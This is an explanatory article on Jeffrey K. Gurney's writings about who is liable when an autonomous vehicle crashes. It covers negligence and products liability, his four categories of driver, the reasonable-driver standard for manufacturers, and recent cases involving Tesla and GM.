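# Jeffrey K. Gurney on who is liable when an autonomous vehicle crashes

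## Gurney's writings and the law they start from

Jeffrey K. Gurney is an American lawyer who has written since 2013 about who should pay, and who should face punishment, when a car that drives itself causes a crash. He focuses on autonomous mode, in which the vehicle's own system drives instead of a person. American law on car crashes developed around human drivers' mistakes, which cause ninety percent of accidents according to *Crashing into the Unknown* (Gurney, 2016). If nobody in the car was driving, the injured person may have no careless driver to sue. That leaves the manufacturer, meaning the company that makes the vehicle or its driving system.

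Gurney does not oppose autonomous vehicles. He cites an estimate by Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman that American road deaths would fall by 21,700 a year once autonomous vehicles made up ninety percent of the market. He compares this with 2013, when 32,719 people died. Even on that hopeful estimate, about 11,000 people a year would still die, and someone would have to be held responsible for the deaths that happened in autonomous mode.

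### Career and works

Gurney wrote his first article on the subject, published in 2013, as a law student at the University of South Carolina, where he graduated in 2014. From 2014 to 2016 he clerked for Timothy M. Cain, a federal trial judge in South Carolina, and *Crashing into the Unknown* appeared during that time. Nelson Mullins, in its profile *Jeffrey K. Gurney*, now lists him as a partner in its Greenville, South Carolina, office whose practice includes mergers, securities, tax and automated vehicle law.

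Gurney made his name by arguing that manufacturers should pay, and he now advises companies on how to manage that risk. Nelson Mullins, the firm he joined in 2018, mentions his work with vehicle manufacturers and distributors in *SC Bar 2019 Tort Law Update*, its notice of a talk he gave that year. *Jeff Gurney elected to Nelson Mullins Partnership* (Who's On The Move, 2021) describes him as helping industry and public bodies to limit their liability for automated vehicles. He published all four of the works that set out his position before he joined the firm.

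In the earliest, "Sue My Car Not Me" (2013), Gurney asks who should be liable when a car causes an accident in autonomous mode. In his abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Legal status of autonomous vehicles* (2014), he argues that the manufacturer should pay by default, and that liability should shift back towards the person in the car according to how well that person could have prevented the crash. He works through four kinds of driver, from the disabled to the attentive. He also argues that products liability, the branch of law under which people can sue the maker or seller of a defective product, did not at the time put the cost of these accidents on the party responsible for them.

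"Driving into the Unknown" (2015) is about criminal law, specifically whom the state can charge when the car itself breaks the law. Frank Douma and Sarah Aue Palodichuk had taken up that question in a 2012 article whose title begins "But Officer, it Wasn't My Fault". A volume from the National Academies Press cites Gurney's article next to theirs.

*Crashing into the Unknown*, which the *Albany Law Review* published in April 2016, deals with the narrower problem of unavoidable crashes, in which the software has to choose what or whom the car hits. Gurney uses the term "crash-optimization algorithm" for the part of the software that makes this choice. He asks whether a car should make it, whether the owner, the manufacturer or the government should set the rule, and how the courts should treat the result.

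Gurney returns to liability in *Imputing Driverhood* (2017), where he recommends that civil courts treat the manufacturer as the car's driver. His test is the "reasonable driver standard" named in the subtitle. Oxford University Press lists the piece as the fourth chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), edited by Lin, Abney and Jenkins.

Gurney has since written *Automated Vehicle Law*, a practitioner's handbook that the American Bar Association published in 2020. It has a wider scope than the four earlier works. The synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's lists regulation, data security and privacy alongside civil liability and criminal law.

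### Levels of automation

In *Practice Implications for the Rise of Automated Vehicles*, a post for young lawyers, Gurney (2018) wrote that any automated feature moves responsibility for some part of the driving from the driver to a manufacturer. He added that legal scholars were widely discussing whether it moves enough to shift legal responsibility for a crash. The answer depends partly on how much of the driving the car does, which engineers and regulators rate on scales.

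Gurney used the scale of driving automation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, set out in 2013. It has five levels, from 0 to 4. In 2014, the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) created the six-level scale now in general use, as standard J3016 (Hindin, 2022, *Preventing a collision with the future*). Federal policy has since adopted the six levels.

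| Level | Federal scale of 2013 | SAE J3016 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver controls everything | No automation |
| 1 | One or more functions are automatic, each working separately | Driver assistance |
| 2 | At least two main functions, such as steering and braking, work together automatically | Partial automation |
| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions and hands back to the driver when they change | Conditional automation |
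| 4 | The car drives itself for the whole trip | High automation |
| 5 | (no such level) | Full automation |

The two scales agree fairly well up to Level 3 but differ above it. Federal Level 4 covered every car that could complete a trip without human help. The SAE splits these cars between Level 4, for those that need no help within set limits such as a particular district or fair weather, and Level 5, for those with no such limits. "Level 4" in Gurney's 2016 article therefore covers more cars than it does in a news story today.

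His argument concerns federal Levels 3 and 4, which correspond to SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5. Cars below Level 3 have no autonomous mode in his sense. A Level 2 car may steer and brake, but a human must still watch the road. Level 3 is awkward because the person behind the wheel may stop driving but must be ready to resume. Lawmakers at first seemed to want a human in that position. Gurney notes that the early statutes in California, Florida, Nevada and the District of Columbia required an easy way for the operator (the person using the vehicle in autonomous mode) to take back control. Google, meanwhile, had decided that people could not be trusted as backup drivers and was planning a car with no steering wheel or pedals.

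In 2016 Gurney placed existing technology between federal Levels 2 and 3, so he was writing about cars the public could not yet use. Progress since has been slower than the industry promised. Volvo had aimed for fully autonomous cars by 2020, and Nissan had promised ten autonomous models within four years, but PropertyCasualty360 reported in *The Latest on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that such cars had still not reached the mass market. Driverless taxis arrived sooner than driverless cars for sale. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in the Phoenix area in 2020.

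Gurney also had very little legislation to work with. Four states and the District of Columbia had passed laws that allowed testing on public roads, but he found that only a Michigan statute dealt with liability for accidents. It limits a vehicle manufacturer's liability when somebody else adds autonomous technology to the vehicle. For everything else he had to start from general tort law, the civil law under which an injured person can claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury.

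### Negligence

Most car accident claims allege negligence, which is the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove four things.

The first element is duty, meaning that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. The second is breach, meaning that the defendant did not take that care. The third, causation, has two parts. The breach must be the cause-in-fact of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened "but for" the breach. It must also be the proximate cause, which keeps people from having to pay for every remote consequence of a mistake. The fourth is damages, an actual loss that money can compensate.

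Proximate cause is the hardest element to define, and courts have used two tests for it. Under a directness test, a defendant is liable for the direct results of a careless act even if they were unforeseeable, while a foreseeability test excludes such results. Gurney illustrates the difference with *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). Railway guards helped a passenger onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel held fireworks, which exploded, and a set of scales fell on a woman standing some way down the platform. The majority of the New York court rejected her claim because nobody could have foreseen that harm from what the guards did. The dissent looked instead at the chain of events that led from the guards' act to her injury.

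Gurney's example of an ordinary case is a driver who looks at her phone, drifts into oncoming traffic and causes an accident. She had a duty to drive with reasonable care and breached it when she took her attention off the road. Both parts of causation are present, because the accident would not have happened if she had left the phone alone, and a collision is a foreseeable result of not watching the road. The accident also caused damage, so she is liable.

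In practice, few such cases need a judge to go through the elements. Drivers must carry insurance, and insurers use their own informal rules to decide who was at fault.

"Reasonable care" is vague, and the best-known attempt to pin it down is a formula by Judge Learned Hand. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke away from its moorings with no one aboard. Hand named three quantities: the probability of an injury (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of the precautions that would prevent it (B). A defendant who skips the precautions is careless if

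B < P × L

that is, if preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm one should have expected.

Suppose the owner of a delivery van knows that its brakes are worn. New brakes cost $300, so B is 300. Without them there is a 1 in 500 chance of a crash before the next service, and a crash would do $400,000 of damage. P × L is 400,000 ÷ 500, or $800. Since 300 is less than 800, an owner who leaves the old brakes in is careless. If the chance of a crash were only 1 in 2,000, the expected harm would be $200, and by the formula the owner could reasonably wait. The answer changes at a probability of about 1 in 1,333. Real cases seldom have such exact figures, and Hand offered the algebra only as a possible way to make the idea clearer.

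### Defective products

An injured person can also sue a manufacturer in negligence, but this is difficult because the plaintiff must show both that the product was defective and that the manufacturer's carelessness caused the defect. A products liability claim is based on the product's condition, and American law recognises three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a mistake in making one unit. For example, if a ladder leaves the factory with a bolt missing, the plaintiff proves the defect by comparing that ladder with the manufacturer's specifications. The manufacturer is liable even if it took every possible care.

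A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers what they need to know about a product's hidden dangers or how to use it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, also requires that reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

In a design defect case, every unit matches the specifications, but the specifications themselves are flawed. The plaintiff cannot compare a bad ladder with a good one, because all the ladders are the same. Courts therefore need another test for defects, and they have two.

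Under the older consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The injured buyer's own beliefs do not matter. Many states have given up this test, though Gurney cites Kansas as one that kept it and Illinois as one that uses both tests. The test's weakness is that ordinary people have no settled expectations about complicated machinery. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court therefore limited it to cases that a product's users can judge from everyday experience, without expert opinion. Five years later, a California appeals court held that even an air bag falls outside everyday experience.

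Most courts now prefer the risk-utility test. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The reasoning is close to Hand's, weighing the cost of the safer design against the harm it would have prevented. Unlike under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff can't rely on common experience alone and has to identify a better design and show that it was reasonable.

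Gurney singles out two defences for manufacturers. One is the state of the art, meaning that no safer design was technologically feasible when the company made the product. The other is comparative fault, which divides damages according to each party's share of the blame. To use invented figures, if a plaintiff loses $100,000 and a jury puts thirty percent of the blame on the plaintiff's own carelessness, the manufacturer pays $70,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which a few states still apply, any carelessness by the plaintiff can defeat the whole claim. Many of the states that compare fault also deny damages to a plaintiff whose share of the blame reaches or exceeds half, depending on the state.

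## The 2013 argument: the manufacturer pays unless the driver could have prevented the crash

In "Sue My Car Not Me", Gurney applies each kind of products liability claim to a crash in autonomous mode and concludes that many victims would have no practical way to make the manufacturer pay. He then proposes that the manufacturer should pay unless the person in the car could have prevented the crash, though a reader could agree that the existing claims fall short and still reject this rule.

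### Why a victim might not be able to sue

A victim would most like to claim a manufacturing defect, because the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing it took care. This claim suits a fault like a missing bolt but not software, since a programming error is normally in the version that every car runs, and the car that crashed matches its specifications exactly. Gurney therefore thought a plaintiff was unlikely to win on this ground even when a bug caused the accident. The malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed when nobody can identify the defect itself, but he thought its limits would make it useless in these cases.

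There are exceptions. *Products liability and driverless cars*, a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes a hypothetical company that accidentally ships one car with a prototype of its braking software, which has a flaw absent from the finished version. That car departs from the specifications, so anyone injured because of the flaw has a manufacturing claim. Such mistakes are presumably rare.

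Failure-to-warn claims also apply in few cases. One thing Gurney says a manufacturer should disclose is that the car may not always protect the person inside it. Manufacturers already warn freely. Mercedes-Benz, for example, told buyers of its automatic braking system to always pay attention to traffic, even with the system on. A warning in the owner's manual also does little for people outside the car. As Brookings notes, the driver of an ordinary car hit by a defective autonomous one generally has no basis for a failure-to-warn claim.

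That leaves design defects, where Gurney expected most cases to end up. In states that still use the consumer-expectations test, he saw some risk to manufacturers because years of hype might lead jurors to expect cars that never crash. But courts may well decide that driving software is too complicated for that test. Under the risk-utility test, the victim needs experts to show that somebody could reasonably have written safer software. Gurney quotes the law professor David Vladeck, who thought that hiring them might be "a dauntingly expensive enterprise" for one plaintiff. Gurney concluded in 2013 that the cost made it infeasible to hold the manufacturer liable for many accidents that an autonomous vehicle causes.

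In an invented example, an autonomous car scrapes a parked van and does $15,000 of damage. To sue the manufacturer, the van's owner needs one expert to find the fault in the software and another to show that a better version was feasible when the company built the car. Together they charge $80,000. American plaintiffs generally pay their own experts, win or lose, so even an owner who recovers the full $15,000 ends up $65,000 poorer than one who never sued. With an even chance of winning, the claim would have to be worth more than $160,000 to justify suing, so a manufacturer that is entirely at fault for a minor crash may never be sued.

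### The default rule

When one company builds the car and another builds the driving system, Gurney's default rule holds the maker of the autonomous technology liable, according to the abstract in *Legal status of autonomous vehicles*. His reason is that "the autonomous vehicle probably caused the accident".

Read literally, that reason is doubtful. Gurney reported in 2016 that Google's cars had been in seventeen accidents over more than two million miles, and that other drivers had caused all of them. On that record, someone else was probably to blame when an autonomous car was in a crash. The reason works better as a comparison between the car and the person sitting in it. If one of them caused the crash, it was probably the car, because the car was driving. On this reading, manufacturers do not have to pay for the carelessness of people outside the car.

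The rule also depends on knowing whether the car was in autonomous mode at the time, which is not always obvious. When a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Autopilot, seemed a possible cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes for the federal government, found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Someone who overrides the system is driving, so Gurney's default would not apply, but it took an investigation to establish the override. A default rule spares victims the search for a better design, but they may still face technical disputes like this one.

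### Four people, one crash

A manufacturer that has to pay for a crash will try to shift part of the cost to the person in the driver's seat. Gurney objects to how ordinary comparative fault would treat that person, according to passages from his article quoted in William Mattar Accident Lawyers' *Product Liability and the Self-Driving Car* (2017). A jury that compared conduct would find someone reading a book behind the wheel more negligent than someone watching the road. Gurney considers freeing people to do other things the major purpose of these cars, and a rule that punished them for it would defeat that purpose. He wants courts to ask how well the person could have prevented the accident, whatever that person was doing beforehand.

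Suppose a car is driving in autonomous mode on a clear, dry road, and a van has broken down in its lane. The software fails to recognise the van, and the car doesn't slow down. Anyone looking through the windscreen has seven seconds to see the crash coming. The car hits the van and injures the van's driver, who sues for $300,000.

Suppose the person in the car is Gurney's Attentive Driver, who watches the road as one would in an ordinary car, perhaps out of distrust or because there is nothing else to do. This person sees the van, notices that the car is not slowing, and has plenty of time to brake. Gurney holds the Attentive Driver liable for most accidents in autonomous mode, and this would surely be one of them.

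The Distracted Driver has chosen to do something else, such as reading, eating or using a phone, and relies completely on the car. This driver could have prevented the crash just by looking up. Gurney shifts part of the liability from the manufacturer to this driver.

The Diminished Capabilities Driver is someone who normally would not be driving, whether an elderly person, a child, or a drunk adult. Such a person might see the van and brake too late, or not understand what was happening. Gurney divides the liability here too. In his abstract, he gives no percentages for either of these two people and does not say which should pay more, so a jury would have to work that out.

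The Disabled Driver cannot drive an ordinary car because of a physical disability, such as blindness or an amputated limb. Because this person cannot use the controls safely, taking over might only make things worse. The manufacturer pays the full $300,000.

In a different crash, the van is in the next lane and the car swerves into it without warning, leaving the driver half a second to react. The Attentive Driver can no more prevent this than the Disabled Driver can, so by Gurney's principle the manufacturer should pay in all four cases. The same is true of any crash in a car with no steering wheel or pedals, like the one Google was planning.

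A driver could realistically have seven seconds to prevent a crash. In *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), the law firm Skadden describes a driver of a semi-autonomous car who had stopped paying any attention to driving and missed a seven-second window to avoid a collision. Skadden thought this suggested that the driver's fault would still matter in such cases.

### Problems with the four drivers

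Under Gurney's scheme, a driver who watched the road pays more than one who read a novel. Few people think about tort law when deciding whether to pay attention, so the effect on behaviour may be small. Still, safety at federal Level 3 depends on somebody being ready to take over, and the scheme puts more liability on drivers who are ready.

The meaning of "could have prevented" is also unclear. In the passage that William Mattar Accident Lawyers quote, Gurney separates the Attentive Driver from the other three as the one who might see an accident coming and prevent it. If the Distracted Driver could not do that, it is hard to see why they should pay anything. The natural answer is that they could have looked up, but that makes liability depend on what they were doing before the crash, which is the question Gurney wanted courts to leave alone.

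An article in the legal newspaper Daily Journal (2014) takes up Gurney's theory on behalf of manufacturers and fills some of this gap. It calls the theory a "safety valve" that relieves the manufacturer of some liability. In its example, a distracted driver is reading the news when it starts to snow. He knows that nobody should use autonomous mode in bad weather but leaves it on, and the car skids into another. He is partly at fault because he knowingly took a risk, which is a much clearer ground for liability than slow reactions. The article also argues that by starting to monitor the car, an alert driver takes on a duty to override it in an emergency. This gives a legal reason for holding attentive drivers liable, but it does not make that result more appealing.

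The article differs from Gurney on people with diminished capabilities. It gives the manufacturer no recourse against them, because they probably could not have intervened. By this group it means people with cognitive problems, but its opening example is Dave, who is too drunk to drive, summons his car by phone and passes out on the back seat. Gurney would hold intoxicated people partly liable. But Dave could not have prevented a crash while asleep, so if liability depends on the ability to prevent one, he belongs with the Disabled Driver. Sparing him liability also has a practical benefit, since he may otherwise drive himself.

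### Can existing law cope?

The Brookings paper argues that much less change is needed. Existing tort and contract law can handle autonomous vehicles, it says, with a few narrow exceptions, such as defects that a third party introduces when it converts an ordinary car into an autonomous one. Courts have applied products liability to new technologies for half a century, and the resulting precedents give manufacturers strong reasons to build safe cars. The paper opposes broad new statutes to protect manufacturers and says Congress should not override the states' liability rules.

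Much of this addresses the fear that lawsuits will keep autonomous vehicles off the road. Gurney worries more that victims will not be able to afford to sue, even though courts may be able to decide their cases.

One of the Brookings examples actually supports Gurney's argument. A Level 2 car crashes because its driver did not take over quickly enough. The injured person says that a better design would have given more warning. The manufacturer replies that the warning was sufficient, and that a longer one would have needed very costly new sensors and gained almost no time. A court can settle this, but it first has to hear evidence about human reaction times, the performance of the existing sensors and the price of better ones, and the injured person has to pay for expert testimony on each.

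Insurance is the best answer to Gurney's argument about cost. Brookings describes how, in some states, a sued driver's insurer has the driver bring the manufacturer into the case, while in others the insurer pays first and seeks repayment from the manufacturer later. An insurer that sees the same software fault in two hundred crashes can spread the cost of its experts over all of them, which the owner of a single van cannot do. This considerably weakens the cost argument where insurance covers the loss. It helps less when the victim is a pedestrian with no policy and the person in the car did nothing wrong, because there may be no claim for a driver's insurer to pay.

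Two law professors go further than Gurney did in 2013. In *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, they argue that as driverless cars become more common, a new legal regime will suit their accidents better than negligence and product defect law. In 2013 Gurney asked courts and legislatures to deal with the problem, and he didn't propose treating the manufacturer as the driver until 2017.

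### Cars that still need a driver

Most of the litigation so far has concerned cars below Gurney's threshold, whose systems steer and brake while a human supervises. His scheme does not strictly apply to these cars, but they do show how people behave when a machine does most of the driving, and his rule depends on that behavior.

In a supervised car, every driver is supposed to be an Attentive Driver, so Tesla and many other carmakers conclude that the driver is wholly responsible when something goes wrong. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that this view is probably wrong about current law and unfair. Carmakers market their systems in ways that win drivers' trust. In 2016, Tesla told customers on its website that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". When that trust is misplaced, the driver may not be able to react in time. Robertson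 expects the manufacturer to be primarily liable in such cases, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's comparative fault.

The fairness argument starts from the idea that the law should put liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and should reward safe behaviour. A computer never gets bored or drunk, and a human copes better with the unexpected, so together they ought to drive better than either alone. In practice the human relies on the computer and supervises it badly. Robertson therefore wants courts to treat the driver and the car as one system when they divide the blame. Robertson also wants buyers to be able to sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a company exaggerates what its car can do, so that the company pays before anybody gets hurt. Robertson still finds gaps that would leave the injured person to bear the loss, which was Gurney's complaint eleven years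 earlier.

The limited evidence on human supervision points the same way. *Driving Uncertainty* discusses how courts should assign liability and cites a four-week field trial of automation in which Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied drivers' disengagement. The law firm Marsh Rickard Bryan, summarising research on partial automation, reports that drivers of the Volvo S90 became more likely to take both hands off the wheel, while drivers of the Range Rover Evoque using adaptive cruise control did not. It adds that disengagement was a major factor in every known death involving a partly automated car. But fatal crashes cannot show how often supervision works, because they leave out the cases where a driver noticed the machine's mistake and braked in time.

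The difference between the two cars matters more for Gurney's argument. If drivers let go of the wheel in one model and not in another, a person's ability to prevent a crash depends partly on how the manufacturer designed the car. Gurney treats that ability as a fact about the person, so a manufacturer could build a car that makes its driver daydream and then use the daydreaming as a defence. Plaintiffs have already made a version of this argument about design. In *Hudson v. Tesla*, a driver whose car was travelling at full speed when it hit a vehicle left on the highway alleged that the system was defective because it failed to identify the obstacle. Skadden uses the case to illustrate the claim that such systems give drivers a false sense of security.

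Sometimes even a fully alert driver would have little chance of preventing a crash. On Thanksgiving Day 2022, a Tesla Model S on San Francisco's Bay Bridge suddenly changed lanes and stopped. The cars behind could not stop in time, and the eight-car pile-up injured nine people. According to reports that Robertson cites, the car's "Full Self-Driving" feature was on, and the driver blamed a software malfunction.

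### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a crash between Tesla and a distracted driver. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, relays the facts from the American site Electrek. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked at the roadside. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

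The jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla and 67 percent on McGee. It awarded about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Autopilot was supervised driver assistance, so McGee had a duty to watch the road. Gurney's operators would not have had that duty in autonomous mode, so the verdict tests his reasoning only by analogy. McGee looks like Gurney's Distracted Driver, since he was physically able to brake but was reaching for a phone, and the jury divided the liability, as Gurney would. It gave McGee the larger share, which makes sense because he was supposed to be in charge. For a car in autonomous mode, Gurney starts by holding the manufacturer liable. The verdict supports Robertson more directly, because he had predicted shared liability for this type of car, although the jury gave the driver a larger share than "primary liability"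 for the manufacturer would suggest.

It does little to answer Gurney's point about cost. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and litigation that long would not be worthwhile over a scraped van. This case involved a death and a severe injury, so the possible award could justify a great deal of expert testimony.

Tesla may not have to pay the full amount. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argue that the trial court failed to apply a limit in Florida law, and that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation. The limit would cap the punitive damages at about $129 million, three times the $43 million in compensatory damages, and reduce the total by roughly $71 million.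 The appeal was still pending when 快科技 reported on it that month. A Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March, but its sponsor can bring it back.

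## Judging the manufacturer as if it were the driver

Gurney's 2013 default rule determines who pays when the car was driving, but it is less helpful when the car may have driven properly. Under the reasonable driver standard in *Imputing Driverhood*, the manufacturer owes damages if a court finds that the car did not drive as a reasonable driver would have.

Gurney worries that under existing law, unexpected and excessive costs could discourage companies from investing in robots, and injured people who get too little compensation could turn against those companies. A driver's liability falls between too much liability and too little, because drivers pay for driving badly but not for every crash they are in.

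The manufacturer has to stand in for the car because the car can't be a defendant. A federal appeals judge remarked in 1984 that robots cannot be sued. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) takes him to mean that nobody can sue a robot as a person.

If the manufacturer is the driver, everyone in the car is presumably a passenger. Passengers rarely have to pay for a driver's mistakes, so the proposal fits badly with Gurney's earlier view that the Attentive Driver should pay for most crashes.

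### Running a red light

Suppose a car in autonomous mode enters a junction four seconds after its light turned red. It hits a hatchback crossing on green, and the hatchback's driver breaks her wrist.

To win a design-defect claim under the risk-utility test, she first has to find out why the car didn't stop. Perhaps low sun blinded a camera, or the software used the signal for another lane. She then needs experts to show that a reasonable alternative design would have stopped the car, and to answer any claim that this design was not yet feasible.

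Under Gurney's standard, the plaintiff has to prove that the car was in autonomous mode, that it ran a red light, that this caused the collision, and what her damages were. A reasonable driver stops at a red light, so she doesn't have to explain what went wrong in the software, and footage from a traffic camera might be enough. In many states, breaking a traffic safety law either counts as negligence in itself or is evidence of it.

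The saving could determine whether the owner of the scraped van in the earlier example sues. He might pay $3,000 for somebody to reconstruct the accident instead of $80,000 for software experts. With $15,000 at stake, the claim is then worth bringing if his chance of winning is better than one in five.

### *Nilsson v. General Motors*

Oscar Nilsson sued a manufacturer in much this way soon after Gurney's chapter came out. His complaint said that a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt changed lanes abruptly on Oak Street in San Francisco on December 7, 2017, and knocked him off his motorcycle. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running the car with a person in the driver's seat. Courthouse News' *Self-Driving Injury* described the lawsuit as possibly the first of its kind.

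Lemberg (2018), in *Lemberg Law Sues General Motors for Injuries from a Self-Driving Car*, quotes the complaint his firm filed that January. Nilsson was riding behind the Bolt when its driver commanded it to change lanes to the left. He rode on into the space it had vacated, and the car veered back into him. He alleged that GM owed him a duty to have its car obey the traffic laws, and that it breached this duty because the car "drove in such a negligent manner", which is almost what a lawyer could have written about a human driver.

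GM had a different account. According to an accident report quoted in Engadget's *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt* (2018), Nilsson had just ridden between two vehicles when he moved into the center lane, glanced off the side of the Bolt and fell over. GM also cited a police report saying he had merged before it was safe. The company agreed to settle about four months after he sued, as Reuters reported in *GM settles lawsuit with motorcyclist hit by self-driving car* (2018), and admitted no fault.

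Because the case settled, the court never decided whether a manufacturer owes other road users a driver's duty of care. Gurney's standard wouldn't have made the case easy either. A reasonable driver does not veer into a motorcyclist, but the jury would still have had to decide whether the Bolt veered or Nilsson merged too early.

Casey, who opens with this crash, thinks the car's records can often settle such disputes. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself. He argues that crash data can support a similar inference about an automated car. This would make proof even cheaper, but only if victims can get the data, which the manufacturer usually holds.

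Some legislatures have applied part of Gurney's idea to traffic rules. A 2017 Texas statute treats the owner of a driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged, but only for judging whether the vehicle obeys traffic law. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule in autonomous mode. Neither measure determines who compensates an injured person.

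### A reasonable human or a reasonable machine

Running a red light is an easy case to judge because humans and machines should both stop. In other situations their abilities differ, and the outcome depends on whether the car is held to the standard of a human driver or of a machine.

Suppose an autonomous car is travelling at 40 miles an hour on an unlit road, and a pedestrian in dark clothes is standing in its lane. An attentive human driver would hit her, because they would see her from 120 feet away and need about 165 feet to stop. The car's laser sensors detect her at 300 feet, which leaves enough room to stop, but the software misclassifies her as a shadow and the car doesn't brake. The car would still not be at fault if it were judged by what an attentive human driver could have done.

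Gurney would probably hold the manufacturer liable. In 2016 he wrote that an autonomous car is likely to owe a greater duty of care than a human driver because it is better at detecting danger. Ordinary negligence law offers some support for this, since the *Restatement* treats a person's above-average skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances in judging whether they were careful enough. A manufacturer whose car can see in the dark arguably has to use that ability.

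Jurors know what a careful human does at a junction, but they would need an expert to explain whether a laser sensor should detect a dark coat at 300 feet. The greater duty would therefore again require some of the expert evidence that made design-defect claims so expensive.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, keep the human driver as the benchmark. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose a statute that creates a legal fiction called the "computer driver" and makes the manufacturer liable for its negligence. They want a statute partly because the federal government regulates vehicle equipment while the states regulate drivers. If the law treated a computer that drives as equipment, responsibility for deciding who is liable could shift from the states to the federal government.

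In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen treat the computer driver as negligent if it falls short of what one would expect of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. They also set out how to judge a human's share of the blame when the computer hands over control, a problem that Gurney left unsettled in discussing his four drivers.

Under their rule, the pedestrian on the dark road would lose her negligence claim. She could still sue over a defective product, since Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, would keep product liability for its more usual role and use negligence for everyday mishaps. This division looks sensible while most crashes involve mistakes a careful human would have avoided. If the cars stop making those mistakes, more of the remaining victims will be in her position, with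 only the expensive product liability claim left.

In the reverse case, any human would have avoided the crash but the machine could not. Suppose a police officer signals traffic to stop at a green light, and no driving system on sale can reliably read hand signals. In a product liability case, the manufacturer could raise a state-of-the-art defense, which Skadden notes is generally enough in many states if the company also took reasonable care. Under Gurney's standard, the manufacturer would be liable because a reasonable driver would have stopped. Courts are similarly strict with learner drivers, whom they generally hold to the same standard as experienced ones. A manufacturer can also limit this risk by keeping its cars off roads they can't yet handle.

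In *Being good (at driving)*, a group led by Waymo researchers proposes one definition of good driving for both humans and machines (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025). They call it "Drivership" and define it as what a driver "ought to do and plausibly can do". They don't offer a legal test, and they expressly set aside the legal meaning of "reasonable", but courts applying Gurney's standard would also have to decide what good driving is.

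The word "ought" excludes bad habits, however common. In 2022, thirty percent of fatally injured drivers in the United States had a blood alcohol level above 0.08 percent, so a benchmark based on how people drive would include drunk driving. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, which is very close to Koopman and Widen's benchmark.

The words "plausibly can" rule out impossible demands. The average passenger car in 2021 needed 132 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour, and one sports car has done it in 86. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues therefore say nobody could expect a car to stop in 75 feet, while 125 feet is feasible and 175 feet is not good enough. The limit is less clear for the officer's hand signals, which humans can follow but this car cannot. If a court considered only what the car could do, the manufacturer would escape liability in the situations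 its car was not ready for.

A court can accept an attentive human as the standard and still not know exactly when that person would have braked. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared two existing models of careful driving with recordings of real drivers. One model generally responded to hazards later than the real drivers, and the other responded earlier. In a close case, each side could hire an expert who prefers the model that helps that side.

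### A good record as a defence

In the red-light case, the manufacturer may want to tell the jury that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. But a human driver with a clean thirty-year record would still be liable for running one red light, because the duty of care is owed to the person in the junction that day. The same should apply to the manufacturer if it is the driver.

Safe cars still save the manufacturer money. Suppose that, over a given distance, human drivers would carelessly injure 100 people and a company's fleet carelessly injures 20. The company pays 20 claims instead of the 100 it would pay if its cars drove as humans do, so it benefits from safer driving without needing a special defence. But many insurers would have shared the cost of the human drivers' 100 claims, while the company has to find the money for its 20 itself, perhaps by charging more for the cars.

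Juries may also find carelessness where there was none. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) think manufacturers are right to worry about liability. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, they discuss hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. After a death, almost any missed precaution can look obvious. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues insist that a risk can be reasonable even if it leads to a severe collision, as long as the driver behaved properly. Negligence law has the same rule for humans, though a jury may find it harder to apply to a large company.

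### Strict liability and insurers who pay first

David Vladeck, whom Gurney had quoted on the cost of experts, would hold the manufacturer strictly liable when its driverless car causes an accident and no one can show what the company did wrong. Vladeck argues that the victim is blameless, that the manufacturer can spread the loss through its prices, and that both sides save the expense of litigating over fault. He also thinks companies may innovate more readily when they can predict their liability.

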